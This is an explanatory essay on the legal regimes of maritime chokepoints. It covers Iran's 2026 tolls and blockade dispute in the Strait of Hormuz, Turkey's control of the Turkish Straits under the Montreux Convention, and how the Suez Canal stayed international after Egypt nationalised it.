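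Crude oil exports recovered because they had other routes and because tanker owners could earn enough to accept the danger, but container traffic did not recover. Jebel Ali in Dubai, the largest container port in the Middle East, handled 90 per cent fewer containers in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and carrying cargo overland from ports outside the strait cost four to five times as much as shipping it through. Qatar had no pipeline to replace its gas tankers and stopped producing liquefied gas on 2 March. In late October the European gas price briefly reached three times its pre-war level. Iran's hold on the strait therefore varied by cargo and was weakest over crude oil, which had first drawn the world's attention.

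### Turning a blockade into a toll

Iran began charging some ships in the first weeks of the war. It set up a channel close to its coast, north of Larak Island, and one ship reportedly paid $2 million to use it. According to Mohamed, Iran's parliament approved a Hormuz Transit Fee Law on 30 March that set charges of up to $2 million a voyage for "security and environmental maintenance". That vote may not have been final. In April the head of a parliamentary committee said parliament planned to pass a toll law, and in mid-November another committee had just finished reviewing a plan for the strait, which still needed a vote of the full chamber.

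The Persian Gulf Strait Authority, an Iranian government agency, administers the charges. It started work on 5 May, and Iran's Supreme National Security Council formally announced it on 18 May, so sources give both dates. The Authority requires every ship to get Iran's permission before crossing. Iran said more than 300 shipping companies had applied by early June. It has since blacklisted 45 tankers for breaking its rules and threatened to act against them, according to Oman Observer's *Iran warns to fine tankers in latest Hormuz escalation* (2026).

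Over the same months, Iran began calling the charges service fees, the only kind the Convention allows, instead of transit fees. The Jerusalem Post's *Legal differences between US, Iran actions in Strait of Hormuz* reports that Iranian officials estimate that fees for security, safety and environmental services could bring in about $40 billion a year. At 138 ships a day, that would average about $800,000 per ship, which seems more than any navigational service costs.

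Shipowners who paid Iran also risked American penalties, as the US Treasury warned on 1 May that paying for passage could expose even non-American companies to sanctions. Yet Trump later proposed that ships pay a fee of 20 per cent of their cargo's value in return for American military protection. At $80 a barrel, a supertanker carrying two million barrels would have owed $32 million, sixteen times Iran's maximum charge. He had dropped the idea by 15 July. The United States has no coast on the strait, so it had even less claim to a toll than Iran.

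Any lasting scheme needs the cooperation of Oman, which holds the southern shore. Oman told the IMO that it opposes transit fees, but Bloomberg reported in June that Oman had privately warned European officials that ships might have to pay for related services. On 26 August a Guard spokesman claimed that Iran and Oman had agreed on each country's share of the strait's waters and revenues. The claim is unconfirmed. A joint statement by the two foreign ministries the day before set out a temporary shared corridor, joint mine clearance, traffic management and talks on a permanent route, but did not mention fees.

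The corridor was still only a plan in November. On 16 November Iranian officials said Iran and Oman had agreed on the route's coordinates, though the authorities of both countries still had to approve it (Hilotin, *Iran, Oman move closer to Hormuz shipping 'deal'*, 2026). Araghchi then flew to Muscat, where the two sides discussed keeping trade flowing, according to Reuters' *Oman, Iran discuss safeguarding maritime corridors, as attacks in Hormuz increase* (2026). They announced no final agreement. Iran has said that a deal with Oman would not reopen the strait until the United States lifts its sanctions and blockade and releases frozen Iranian assets.

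In early December, ships in the strait face two rival systems. Iran insists that they get its permits and use its lanes. The United States keeps the Omani side open with warships, and on 20 November it threatened action against ships that take on Iranian cargo at sea.

### Where the law stands

Iran has long held that it owes foreign ships only innocent passage. A country at war may also exclude its enemy's ships from its own waters, and the traditional law of naval warfare lets it stop and search neutral ships for enemy supplies. Bruel thought Denmark would have kept this power in the Sound. Keeping out American and Israeli ships is therefore the easiest part of Iran's policy to defend. It is much harder to justify firing on neutral tankers for using a lane along the Omani coast, where Iran has no sovereignty.

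Yoav Harris, a maritime lawyer, told The Jerusalem Post that Iran has attacked all ships that failed to coordinate with it, without distinguishing enemies from neutrals. This is his main objection, and he considers it "very close" to piracy. It cannot literally be piracy, which only private crews, not governments, can commit.

Harris thinks the American blockade can be lawful even though the Convention promises unimpeded passage. The San Remo Manual, a 1994 expert restatement of the law of naval warfare, allows a blockade that is openly declared, actually enforced and applied impartially to ships of all nations. The blockade cannot aim to starve civilians and must let humanitarian relief through. The US military says it stops only ships that use Iranian ports and lets all others cross. That is a real difference from Iran's policy, though perhaps a smaller one than Harris suggests. He also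 says a blockading navy must stop ships and may not simply shoot at them. American aircraft have disabled tankers with missiles, usually after warnings, and three Indian sailors died in one such attack in June.

A disagreement about the war itself underlies this. Golchin and Sadat Meidani, writing on EJIL: Talk!, call the American war illegal and treat Iran's controls as a response to an existential threat. If they are right about the war, the blockade is also illegal, because the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes blockading another country's ports. Even so, an illegal attack on Iran would not obviously give it rights over the ships of countries that did not attack it.

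The disagreement over the charges is narrower than it looks. Mohamed argues that they have no legal basis whether or not transit passage binds Iran. Iran is responsible for the Authority's actions because the Authority is an organ of the state. Cooperation with Oman cannot make the present charges lawful, though Mohamed accepts that it might eventually provide a lawful alternative.

Golchin and Sadat Meidani think the argument about tolls has distracted from the better question of who should pay to keep an important strait safe. They propose a fund on the Malacca model. The defence analyst Lynette Nusbacher, also quoted in The Jerusalem Post, agrees that countries may charge for services. The newspaper adds that Iran cannot charge for safety when it is the source of the danger. This objection weakens Iran's case for service fees. A pilot who guides a ship through a minefield does provide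 a service, but the ship needs it only because Iran laid the mines.

### Why no court can hear the dispute

International courts can judge only states that have agreed to let them. States that join the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea give that agreement, but neither Iran nor the United States has joined, so even members such as Japan and Greece cannot use the Convention's courts against Iran.

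The International Court of Justice cannot hear the case either unless both governments agree to submit it, as Britain and Albania eventually did over the Corfu Channel, and neither has shown any interest. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's complaint about American actions that included mining its harbours. Iran accepts jurisdiction in advance only for a narrow class of disputes about state immunity. A 1955 friendship treaty between the two countries once allowed the Court to rule on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms during the tanker war of the 1980s, but the United States gave notice in 2018 that it was ending the treaty. The UN General Assembly could ask the Court for an advisory opinion, which would carry weight but not be binding.

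Political bodies have done no better. On 7 April Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution from Bahrain that called on states to protect shipping in the strait, even after Bahrain removed language allowing force.

Mohamed concludes that user states could still buy out Iran's charges, as the trading nations bought out Denmark's in 1857. A buyout fits the law well, but the politics are harder than they were then. Denmark wanted money, which the trading nations could pay, while Iran wants sanctions relief and an end to the blockade, which only the United States can grant. Any country that paid Iran without American consent would also risk sanctions. Denmark gave up its dues for good, but Iran would still have the boats, drones and missiles it needs to start charging again.

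## How did the Montreux Convention give Turkey control and still satisfy its rivals?

The 1936 Montreux Convention returned military control of the straits between the Mediterranean and the Black Sea to Turkey, and it has lasted because Turkey's rivals also got something they wanted. The Soviet Union got a ceiling on the foreign fleets that could enter the Black Sea. Britain kept the right to send a small fleet there, and its merchant ships kept their free passage. Turkey may close the straits to warships in some kinds of war, but never to neutral trade.

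The Turkish Straits are two narrow channels, the Dardanelles and the Bosporus, with the Sea of Marmara between them. The Bosporus runs through the middle of Istanbul and is 700 metres wide at its narrowest. *The Turkish Straits and the Black Sea* (Hong, 2026) cites an American estimate that 3.7 million barrels of oil a day passed through the straits in the first half of 2025, about 5 per cent of the world's seaborne oil trade.

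### A commission without soldiers

For more than two centuries before Montreux, the rules for the straits changed often, usually after a war. Ziyi Wang's *Reprioritizing the Black Sea After the War in Ukraine* (2026) counts fourteen treaties up to and including Montreux in 1936, an average of one every seventeen years. One of them, the 1920 Treaty of Sèvres, never took effect, but the rules changed often even without it. The longest gap between successive treaties was 63 years, and Montreux has now lasted ninety.

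The Montreux Convention replaced a 1923 treaty from Lausanne, where Turkey made peace with the victors of the First World War. According to the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Convention Relating to the Regime of the Straits*, the earlier treaty opened the straits to every country's warships in peace and in war, and when Turkey was neutral, it could not interfere with any of them. In peacetime, no country could send a force into the Black Sea larger than the strongest fleet already there, but every country could always send three ships of up to 10,000 tons each.

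Turkey also had to disarm the shores. It could station 12,000 soldiers in Istanbul, but elsewhere it could keep no forts or artillery within 15 kilometres of the Bosporus or on the Gallipoli peninsula beside the Dardanelles. A Straits Commission, with a Turkish president and seats for nine other countries, checked that warships obeyed the rules and reported each year to the League of Nations, but it had no forces of its own. The signatories promised to respond to any attack on the straits by whatever means the League's Council chose, and Britain, France, Italy and Japan were bound to do so even if the others did not.

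By 1936 that promise was worth little. Japan had left the League. Italy, one of Turkey's four named protectors, had invaded Abyssinia (now Ethiopia) and was fortifying islands it held off the Turkish coast, which made it the country Turkey had most reason to fear. Turkey's foreign minister argued that the collective guarantee was too slow to be useful, and that the 1923 rules left Turkey unable to defend itself when war threatened but had not yet begun. Turkey asked the signatories for a conference, whereas Germany had just sent its army into the Rhineland in breach of its own treaties.

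### What the rivals wanted

The conference opened in Montreux, Switzerland, in June 1936 and lasted four weeks. Britain wanted to keep the Soviet fleet from threatening its Mediterranean routes. The Soviet Union wanted better terms for its warships than for those of countries outside the Black Sea. *Managing Montreux* (de Waal, 2026) points out that both also wanted good relations with Turkey, which gave the Turks unusual bargaining power.

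Wang adds in *How to manage a geopolitical chokepoint* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026) that British ships made up more than 20 per cent of the tonnage passing through the straits, and that London preferred a Turkish gatekeeper to a German or Soviet one. Germany, which was not a signatory, complained that the terms favoured Moscow, and it threatened to enlarge its navy. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, replied that Russia would never willingly leave the defence of the Black Sea to an old adversary.

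### Free trade, with a bill for the lighthouses

Article 2 of the *1936 Convention Regarding the Regime of the Straits* (1936; full text reproduced by the Centre for International Law) gives merchant ships "complete freedom of transit and navigation" in peacetime, by day and night, under any flag and with any cargo. They must stop once for a health check and report their name, nationality, tonnage, destination and last port, but pilots are optional.

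Turkey may charge for three services, at fixed rates in gold francs per ton of a ship's net tonnage, a measure of its cargo space. The health check costs 0.075 francs a ton, and the lifeboats and fog signals cost 0.10. Lighthouses and buoys cost 0.42 for ships up to 800 tons and 0.21 above that. If the higher rate applies only to the first 800 tons, a ship of 10,000 tons owes 4,018 gold francs, which also covers the return voyage if the ship comes back within six months. The charges may not exceed what the services cost plus a reasonable reserve, and any discount must apply to ships of every flag.

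At Montreux the users agreed to share the cost of keeping the straits safe, but not to pay for passage. Turkey therefore has a clearer right to income than strait states under the 1982 Convention, where their right to charge for a lighthouse is doubtful.

### Counting warships by the ton

Countries must notify Turkey through diplomatic channels before sending warships through the straits. The normal notice period is eight days, but the treaty describes fifteen as "desirable" for countries with no Black Sea coast. Turkey now treats fifteen days as the rule for those countries, according to a summary by the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

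No more than nine foreign warships, totaling at most 15,000 tons, may be in transit at any one time. Tonnage here means standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel. Wang describes the 15,000-ton limit as a restriction only on states outside the Black Sea, but Article 14 applies it to all foreign navies. As an exception, Black Sea states may send through a single large warship with up to two destroyers. They may also send submarines through to join their base for the first time or to go for repairs. Other states may not send submarines, or warships that exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than eight inches.

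Article 18 limits what outsiders may keep in the Black Sea itself:

- All outside countries together may have 30,000 tons there. The ceiling rises, to a maximum of 45,000, if the strongest Black Sea fleet grows at least 10,000 tons beyond its size in 1936.
- One outside country may have at most two-thirds of the total.
- No outside warship may stay longer than 21 days.

The ceiling has long since reached its maximum, so Turkey now applies limits of 45,000 tons in total and 30,000 for one country.

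An annex to the treaty lists three old training cruisers of the Japanese navy, the *Asama* (9,240 tons), the *Yakumo* (9,010) and the *Iwate* (9,180). Suppose Japan had wanted to send all three into the Black Sea in 1936.

| Rule | Limit in 1936 | Japan's ships | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and guns of each ship | 10,000 tons, 8-inch (203 mm) guns | At most 9,240 tons, 200 mm guns | Allowed |
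| Ships in transit at once | 9 | 3 | Allowed |
| Tonnage in transit at once | 15,000 | 27,430 | One ship at a time |
| One outside country's tonnage in the Black Sea | 20,000 | 27,430 | Two ships at most |
| All outside tonnage in the Black Sea | 30,000 | 27,430 | Depends on who else is there |

The two lightest cruisers together weigh 18,190 tons, so no two could pass together. The third would have to wait until one of the others had left the Black Sea. If other outside navies already had 12,000 tons there, the remaining 18,000 would be enough for only one of Japan's ships. Under today's limits all three could be there at once if other outside navies left enough room. If they entered a day apart, they would have about 19 days together before the first had to leave.

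Japan requested and received one small concession. Two of its three old training ships could visit ports in the straits at the same time, and Turkey would count their combined tonnage as 15,000 tons.

### War, and who decides that there is one

The Convention has a rule for each of four situations, which the law of the sea lacks.

| Situation | Merchant ships | Warships |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | Free passage | Free passage within the limits |
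| War, Turkey neutral (Article 19) | Free passage | Countries at war may not pass, except to return to base; others pass as in peacetime |
| Turkey considers itself in imminent danger of war (Article 21) | Free passage, by day and on a route that Turkey sets | Turkey decides |
| Turkey at war (Article 20) | Free passage for countries not fighting Turkey, if their ships do not help its enemy; by day and on a set route | Turkey decides |

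Article 19 also allows passage to ships going to help a victim of aggression under certain mutual-defence treaties that bind Turkey. Under Article 21, Turkey may stop a country's ships from returning home if that country caused the danger.

Turkey took over the commission's duties along with its powers. When a navy gives notice of a passage, Turkey must tell the other parties' representatives in Ankara the tonnage and date. It must also collect tonnage figures from the Black Sea fleets twice a year and publish an annual report on warship movements. Montreux thus requires Turkey to share information that a state controlling a hub would usually keep to itself, so each rival can check the others' ships and Turkey's tonnage calculations.

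Nobody can check Turkey's judgement about war in the same way. If Turkey invoked Article 21, two-thirds of the League's Council and a majority of the parties could together make it stop, but the League dissolved in 1946. Two US Navy officers, Adam Aliano and Russell Spivak, find in *The Montreux Convention and Turkey’s Impact on Black Sea Operations* (Articles of War, 2022) that the UN might take over the Council's role but does not have to. If the role passed to the Security Council, Russia or any of the other four permanent members could veto a decision.

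The treaty had a fixed term of twenty years. Since 1956, any party has been able to end it with two years' notice, although the principle of free transit would survive. Parties may also propose amendments at five-year intervals, the latest of which ended in November 2026. Most amendments need a unanimous vote, but changes to the tonnage limits need the support of three-quarters of the parties, including Turkey and three-quarters of the Black Sea states. According to de Waal, no party had used either the termination or the amendment procedure by July 2026.

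### The Second World War and Stalin's demands

Turkey stayed neutral for most of the Second World War and used the Convention's wartime rules to keep German and Italian warships out of the Black Sea. Germany had to move six submarines overland and down the Danube to fight the Soviet navy there. Just Security's *The Russia-Ukraine Conflict, the Black Sea, and the Montreux Convention* finds no other use of the wartime rules before 2022.

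The treaty's weak point was that it defined a merchant ship as any ship that did not count as a warship. Germany sent naval auxiliaries through disguised as civilian ships, and Britain and the Soviet Union protested. Turkey eventually searched a group of these ships, found military equipment and turned them away. In June 1944 it banned suspicious vessels. Russia has exploited the same gap more recently. Yörük Işık, who tracks ships in the Bosporus, told de Waal that civilian cargo ferries had openly carried Russian weapons through the straits, and that Turkey probably knew, though the shipments had stopped by about mid-2025.

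The wartime closure protected the Soviet Union's southern coast, but Stalin still wanted to replace the treaty. He complained to his allies that it let Turkey keep "a hand on Russia's throat". In 1945 and 1946 the Soviet Union demanded joint control of the straits and a permanent military presence there. The treaty's fixed term had a decade left, so the Soviet Union could not end it, and any amendment needed Turkey's vote.

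Those clauses would have mattered little if Stalin had used force. Britain and the United States had been sympathetic to some revision, but they came to see Stalin's demands as a bid to dominate the eastern Mediterranean and backed Turkey, which joined NATO in 1952. The treaty survived because the Western powers decided to defend Turkey, something the Lausanne guarantors had never had to show they would do.

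### Whom did the 2022 closure help?

After the Cold War, Turkey applied the peacetime limits strictly and avoided declaring that there was a war. When Russia fought Georgia in 2008, Turkey stopped two American hospital ships from entering the Black Sea because of the tonnage limits, which allow only 8,000 tons for humanitarian missions. Turkey did not treat that conflict or Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 as a war under the Convention, so Russian warships continued to pass.

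Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and Ukraine immediately asked Turkey to close the straits. Six Russian landing ships and a submarine had already gone through legally that month, as Raul Pedrozo of the US Naval War College explains in Articles of War's *Closing the Turkish Straits in Times of War*. According to Völkerrechtsblog, President Zelensky publicly thanked Turkey for closing the straits, but Turkey then denied having done so. On 27 February the Turkish foreign minister, Mevlüt Çavuşoğlu, called the fighting a war, which brought Article 19 of the convention into effect. The next day he warned all governments, including those not at war, against sending warships through.

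Lawyers objected to the second step. Article 19 closes the straits to the countries at war and keeps them open to everyone else, and Lawfare, an American legal site, concluded that a total ban would breach the Convention. Pedrozo thought only Article 21 could justify one, but that Turkey would struggle to show it was in danger because it was on friendly terms with both sides. Yurtsever, on the news site Turkish Minute, quotes the defence minister as citing Articles 19, 20 and 21 together, which left the legal basis unclear because Article 19 applies only when Turkey is neutral and Article 20 only when it is at war.

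Turkish officials gave de Waal a better explanation. In February 2022 Turkey made two verbal agreements, which one official called "Montreux Plus". Russia agreed not to bring back ships of its Black Sea Fleet that were elsewhere when the war began, although Article 19 entitled them to return to base. In exchange, NATO countries outside the Black Sea agreed not to send their own ships there. If that account is right, Turkey kept outsiders away more by persuading them than by closing the straits. It would also explain why nobody complained to the UN.

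Ukraine gained most in the first months. Turkish officials estimate that up to thirty Russian warships could have returned to the Black Sea, and Turkey refused a Russian request to send in four others. Russia therefore could not easily replace its losses after Ukraine sank the *Moskva*, the flagship of the Black Sea Fleet, in April 2022. Before the war, more than 90 per cent of Ukraine's farm exports left through Black Sea ports, and Russia failed to capture or permanently blockade the largest, Odesa.

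The closure was only part of the reason. Ukraine did the damage with missiles and sea drones, and Russia could still bring smaller ships from the Caspian by canal and fire cruise missiles from ships already in the Black Sea. Wang thinks shore-based missiles have made the tonnage limits less important than they were in 1936.

Russia accepted the arrangement because it kept NATO's navies out, and both sides in the war welcomed it. De Waal also suggests that Russia may not have wanted its absent ships back, since they could have been trapped and sunk. But the rule worked against Ukraine in January 2024, when Turkey refused passage to two minehunters that Britain had given to the Ukrainian navy, because they were now warships of a country at war. By then several hundred mines had entered the Black Sea, and Turkey said it was leading the clearance with Bulgaria and Romania.

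Merchant ships remain free to pass, but Hong argues that this freedom is worth less when ships face attack on the other side of the straits. Attacks hit two commercial tankers in the Black Sea in November 2025 and another in March 2026. Free passage also helps Russia sell its oil. Işık estimates that about a fifth of the five to fifteen tankers passing each day belong to Russia's "shadow fleet".

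The warship restrictions are still in force. Фещук's *Турция не будет смягчать режим прохода военных судов в Черное море* (2026), on the Russian state news site Vesti, repeats a Turkish newspaper's report that some NATO countries want Turkey to ease them, and quotes an unnamed Turkish official who rules it out. Turkey's defence minister, Yaşar Güler, confirmed in late October that the restrictions will stay for as long as the war lasts, according to *Туреччина не відкриє для військових кораблів свої протоки* (2026), a Ukrainian report from BlackSeaNews. Turkish officials had told de Waal that a ceasefire alone would not be enough to lift them.

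### Does a chokepoint need a contented gatekeeper?

Wang's essay for Engelsberg Ideas, written after Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, argues from this history that a chokepoint needs a gatekeeper that is strong enough to enforce the rules and content with the existing order. The arrangement must also suit every great power with an interest in the waterway. By this account, the Ottoman Empire failed because it was too weak to resist Russia, and the Lausanne commission failed because it relied on a loose international guarantee. Turkey today has the second-largest standing army in NATO and does not want to change the treaty. Wang sees no prospect of such a regime at Hormuz until trust between Iran and its adversaries slowly recovers.

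Strength does seem to matter, since Denmark lost control of the Sound when Germany occupied the country in 1940. The claim about contentment is harder to assess. Turkey spent years trying to overturn the Lausanne rules and came to defend the status quo only after it gained control in 1936, so its contentment was partly a result of the treaty. That makes Wang's rule more useful to a negotiator, who can't choose which state owns a strait but can offer that state terms worth defending.

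A regime built this way depends on one government's judgement. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *Regarding the 90th Anniversary of the Signing of the Convention* (2026) that Turkey has applied the rules impartially. Other governments can check that claim for the tonnage limits by adding up the ships' tonnage. They have no such check on the decision that a war exists, which Turkey declined to make in 2008 and 2014 and made in 2022. Wang credits the Convention's success to its clarity, which is right for the peacetime limits, but the wartime triggers are ambiguous, as Aliano and Spivak complain.

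Turkey has also interpreted the treaty's ship categories loosely when that suited it. The treaty gives aircraft carriers no right to pass, and Turkey bars them. But during the Cold War, Turkey let Soviet carriers through, accepting the Soviet label "aircraft-carrying cruisers". Refusing might have led Moscow to demand a new treaty.

Turkey might also build a route around the Bosporus. In 2011 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan announced a canal to the west of it, on which Turkey could charge tolls. A group of 104 retired admirals warned in an open letter that the canal would undermine the Convention. Wang worries that other states could cite a new route as a change of circumstances and demand new negotiations. The canal would loosen the treaty's limits on Turkey less than its supporters and critics suggest. Ships from the Mediterranean would still have to pass through the Dardanelles and the Sea of Marmara,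 where the treaty applies, and the limits on outside fleets in the Black Sea would apply whichever route they took. Turkey would mainly gain tolls, and few captains would pay them while the Bosporus stayed free and reasonably quick. In 2025 the transport minister said the project was on hold, and de Waal attributes the delay more to money than to politics.

The objection Wang takes most seriously is that the Convention depended on luck. Britain, the Soviet Union and Germany wanted different things in 1936, and Turkey could play them off against one another. In the February 2026 policy brief, Wang calls attempts to adapt Montreux to other chokepoints "meritless" because those conditions were so unusual. In the later essay, Wang is more hopeful and treats the Convention as a framework that a calmer Persian Gulf might one day use. The two positions are compatible if the brief rejects copying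 the treaty's terms and the essay supports borrowing its principle, but the evidence for that principle still comes mainly from one case.

Luck explains how Turkey got the treaty better than it explains why the treaty has lasted. Since the 1950s, any party has been able to end it on two years' notice, but none has, even during the Cold War or the current war in Ukraine. If the treaty ended, Russia would lose the cap on NATO's ships, countries outside the Black Sea would lose the certainty of limited access, and Turkey would lose its wartime powers. They would then have to negotiate again at a new conference, with no guarantee of doing as well.

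## How did Suez stay an international canal after Egypt took it over?

Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal in 1956, but it never renounced the 1888 treaty that opened the canal to every country's ships. The treaty did not depend on the company, so Egypt was still bound by it after the takeover. In 1957 Egypt also made promises about tolls and disputes. The canal has stayed open to most countries since then, except from 1967 to 1975, when the conflict between Egypt and Israel closed it. Israeli ships had no secure right to use it until the two countries made peace in 1979.

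### A canal is open because its owner promised

Ships have a right to pass through a natural strait even if their country has no treaty with the states on its shores, but they have no such right in a canal. A canal runs through land that a state already owns, somebody has to pay to dig and dredge it, and the 1982 Convention's rules on straits don't cover it. Unless the state has signed a treaty, it may close the canal or charge what it likes. Panama guarantees access to its canal by treaty, and Germany once had to do the same for the Kiel Canal, which joins the North Sea to the Baltic.

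The leading judgment on canals concerned the Kiel Canal. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the merchant ships and warships of all countries at peace with Germany. In March 1921 German officials turned away the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship that a French company had chartered to carry 4,200 tons of munitions to a Polish naval base at Danzig. Germany had declared itself neutral in the war between Poland and Russia, and it argued that a neutral country could refuse to let arms through. The ship waited eleven days and then took the longer route through the Danish straits.

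Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued Germany. In *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany and awarded 140,749 francs for the delay, the detour and the extra fuel. Germany had argued that neutrality was an essential part of its sovereignty, which it could not have signed away in advance. The judges held that a treaty restricts how a state uses its sovereignty without ending it, since "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". They agreed that courts should read a doubtful restriction narrowly, but found this one clear. They also pointed to Suez and Panama, where warships of countries at war had passed without anyone accusing the canal's owner of taking sides.

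Three of the twelve judges dissented. Two of them, Dionisio Anzilotti and Max Huber, thought a state's right to protect its own security was too basic for a general promise of free passage to override. Egypt would later make much the same argument about Israel. The victors of the First World War had imposed the Kiel promise on Germany, which repudiated it in 1936.

### What nine governments promised in 1888

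A company with mostly French shareholders dug the Suez Canal through Egypt, then a self-governing province of the Ottoman Empire, and opened it in 1869. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, which worried the other powers whose ships used the canal. In 1888 Britain, France, Germany, Russia, Ottoman Turkey and four other states signed the *Convention Respecting the Free Navigation of the Suez Maritime Canal*, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database. They did not invite Egypt to the talks, according to Wikipedia's article *Convention of Constantinople*.

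Article I keeps the canal "free and open, in time of war as in time of peace", to merchant ships and warships "without distinction of flag", and forbids anyone to blockade it. Even ships of a country at war with the canal's own sovereign may pass, whereas Germany could turn its enemies' ships away from the Kiel Canal.

Several other articles let the ships of warring countries through the canal but ban fighting in it or its ports. A warship of a country at war must cross without delay, may stay in port for only 24 hours, and must wait 24 hours before following an enemy ship out. Armies may not land troops or munitions, except for up to 1,000 men when an accident blocks the canal. The signatories' diplomats in Egypt were to watch over the treaty, meeting once a year and whenever three of them saw a threat. They could warn the Egyptian government and demand that it remove an obstruction, but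 they had no forces.

Article X, the security exception, lets the Ottoman Sultan and the Khedive, Egypt's ruler, do what they find necessary to defend Egypt and keep public order with their own forces. It overrides four other articles, which cover fighting, troop landings, warships in the canal and the diplomats' supervision. Article I, which guarantees free passage, is not among them, and Article XI adds that defensive measures "shall not interfere with the free use of the Canal". The most natural reading is that Egypt may put soldiers and guns beside the canal but may not turn ships away.

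Britain weakened the treaty by signing with a reservation. Milestone Documents' *Gamal Abdel Nasser on the Nationalization of the Suez Canal* quotes the British delegates as refusing to apply any rule incompatible with Egypt's "transitory and exceptional state", meaning the British occupation. Britain had the only foreign army beside the canal, so the exemption went to the outside power best able to close it. Britain dropped the reservation on 8 April 1904, in an agreement with France that settled their rivalry over Egypt and Morocco. But the two governments also suspended the diplomats' yearly meeting, so the treaty came into force without its regular inspection.

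Britain kept the canal open to all sides in some conflicts but not in others. In 1904 it let Russian warships through on their way to fight Japan, Britain's ally. In 1935 Italian troopships used the canal on their way to conquer Abyssinia. But in both world wars Britain kept its enemies' ships out.

### The operator and the guarantee

By 1956 Egypt was independent, and the last British troops had just left the canal. The Universal Suez Canal Company still ran the canal under a concession that would expire in 1968. On 26 July President Gamal Abdel Nasser signed a decree transferring the company to the state (CVCE, *Decree of Gamal Abdel Nasser on the nationalisation of the Suez Canal*, 1956). The United States and Britain had just withdrawn an offer to help pay for a dam at Aswan, and Nasser said that canal tolls would pay for the dam instead.

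The United States, Britain and France protested in the US State Department's *Tripartite Statement Issued at London, August 2, 1956*. They accepted that a sovereign state may nationalise property, but said the canal company was different because its shareholders, directors, staff and duties had always been international. They wanted an international system to run the canal. The Egyptian Mission to the United Nations replied in *Middle East* that it was an Egyptian company like any other and that nationalising it left Egypt's international commitments intact.

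Egypt had the stronger legal argument. Article XIV of the 1888 treaty says that its obligations do not end with the company's concession, so the signatories had already separated the guarantee of passage from the question of who ran the canal. Egypt would have been running the canal under the same treaty within twelve years anyway. The canal's users worried that a government might use it for political ends, which a company that depended on tolls had little reason to do. The worry was fair, but the company was a weak safeguard, because Egypt had been stopping Israeli ships since 1948, while the company was running the canal.

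In September, governments that had met in London set up the Suez Canal Users' Association to manage their own ships' traffic by hiring pilots and collecting tolls. Its founding declaration, printed in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (1957), committed it to "due regard for the rights of Egypt" and to seeking Egyptian cooperation. Egypt refused to cooperate and soon showed that it could run the canal without the association. Most of the foreign pilots walked out in mid-September, but Egyptian pilots and new recruits kept the ships moving.

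Diplomacy nearly settled the dispute. The UN Security Council's *118 (1956). Resolution of 13 October 1956* (1956) set out six requirements for a settlement, and Egypt agreed to them. Ships should pass without discrimination, Egypt's sovereignty should be respected, and no country's politics should affect how the canal ran. Egypt and the users should agree on tolls, part of the income should go to improving the canal, and arbitrators should settle what Egypt owed the company.

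Sixteen days later Israel invaded Sinai. Britain and France, two of the canal's leading users, had secretly planned the attack with Israel and then joined it, saying they were protecting the canal. Egypt sank ships in the canal and closed it for about five months. Under American pressure the British and French left before the end of the year, and the UN cleared the wrecks. To recover about $8.2 million of the cost, the UN charged shipowners a 3 per cent surcharge on tolls from September 1958.

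### Egypt writes its own guarantee

The invasion ended any prospect of international operation, but the canal's users still wanted a firmer guarantee than Nasser's word. On 24 April 1957 Egypt's foreign minister, Mahmoud Fawzi, sent the UN the *Déclaration sur le canal de Suez et sur les arrangements* (Fawzi 1957), which filled some of the gaps in the 1888 treaty.

| Test | 1888 Convention | 1957 declaration |
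|---|---|---|
| Who may pass? | Ships of every flag | Ships of all nations, "within the limits of" the Convention |
| What may the holder charge? | No rule | The rates agreed with the company in 1936; rises above 1 per cent a year need negotiation or, if that fails, arbitration |
| When may the holder stop passage? | Never, though Egypt may defend itself | No new rule |
| Who judges disputes? | No court; diplomats may report dangers | Arbitrators for tolls and complaints of discrimination; the International Court of Justice for disputes between parties to the Convention |

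A new Suez Canal Authority would run the canal, pay 5 per cent of its gross receipts to the government and put 25 per cent into a fund for improvements. If a shipowner's complaint was not resolved, either side could take it to a three-member tribunal. Each side would name one member, and the president of the International Court of Justice would choose the third if they could not agree.

An earlier draft, which Fawzi gave the American ambassador in March, shows how much the users gained by commenting on it. That draft, in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Egypt to the Department of State*, left larger toll increases to negotiation and didn't specify what would happen if the talks failed. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Egypt* records Washington's proposal that Egypt agree on these increases with user representatives chosen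 by the UN, or else go to arbitration. Egypt accepted arbitration but left out the representatives. It also added the words "within the limits of" to the draft.

Those four words annoyed France most. At the UN Security Council's *776th Meeting* (1957), the French delegate said they meant that Egypt would apply the Convention as it chose and go on excluding Israel, and that Egypt could cancel a one-sided declaration as easily as it had issued it. Cuba's delegate said a government's declaration lasts only as long as the government. The American delegate objected that users would have no organised say, and he accepted the arrangement only provisionally, with American ships paying their tolls under protest.

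Some of these objections lost force. In July 1957 Fawzi formally accepted the International Court's jurisdiction over disputes about the 1888 Convention, provided that the other side did too. In 1974 the Court ruled, in a case about France's announcement that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, that a public promise can bind a state even if nobody else signs it. Nasser's declaration has also lasted more than half a century beyond his government.

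The limit on tolls has not held up as well. The Authority raised tolls by 15 per cent for most ships in January 2023 alone. The cost of sailing round Africa is now the main restraint on them, since a shipowner will pay no more than the canal saves.

### The ships Egypt kept out

France was right about Israel. During the 1948 war, Egypt had begun stopping Israeli ships and searching neutral ships for goods bound for Israel. On 1 September 1951 the Security Council adopted Resolution 95, which called on Egypt to end restrictions on ships and goods "wherever bound". COJS's *September 1, 1951 Suez Canal*, from an online archive of Jewish history, quotes the Council's reasoning that the armistice between the two countries had lasted nearly two and a half years and was permanent in character, so neither could claim to be actively at war or to need a right of search for self-defence. Egypt did not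 comply, and in 1954 the Soviet Union vetoed a further resolution.

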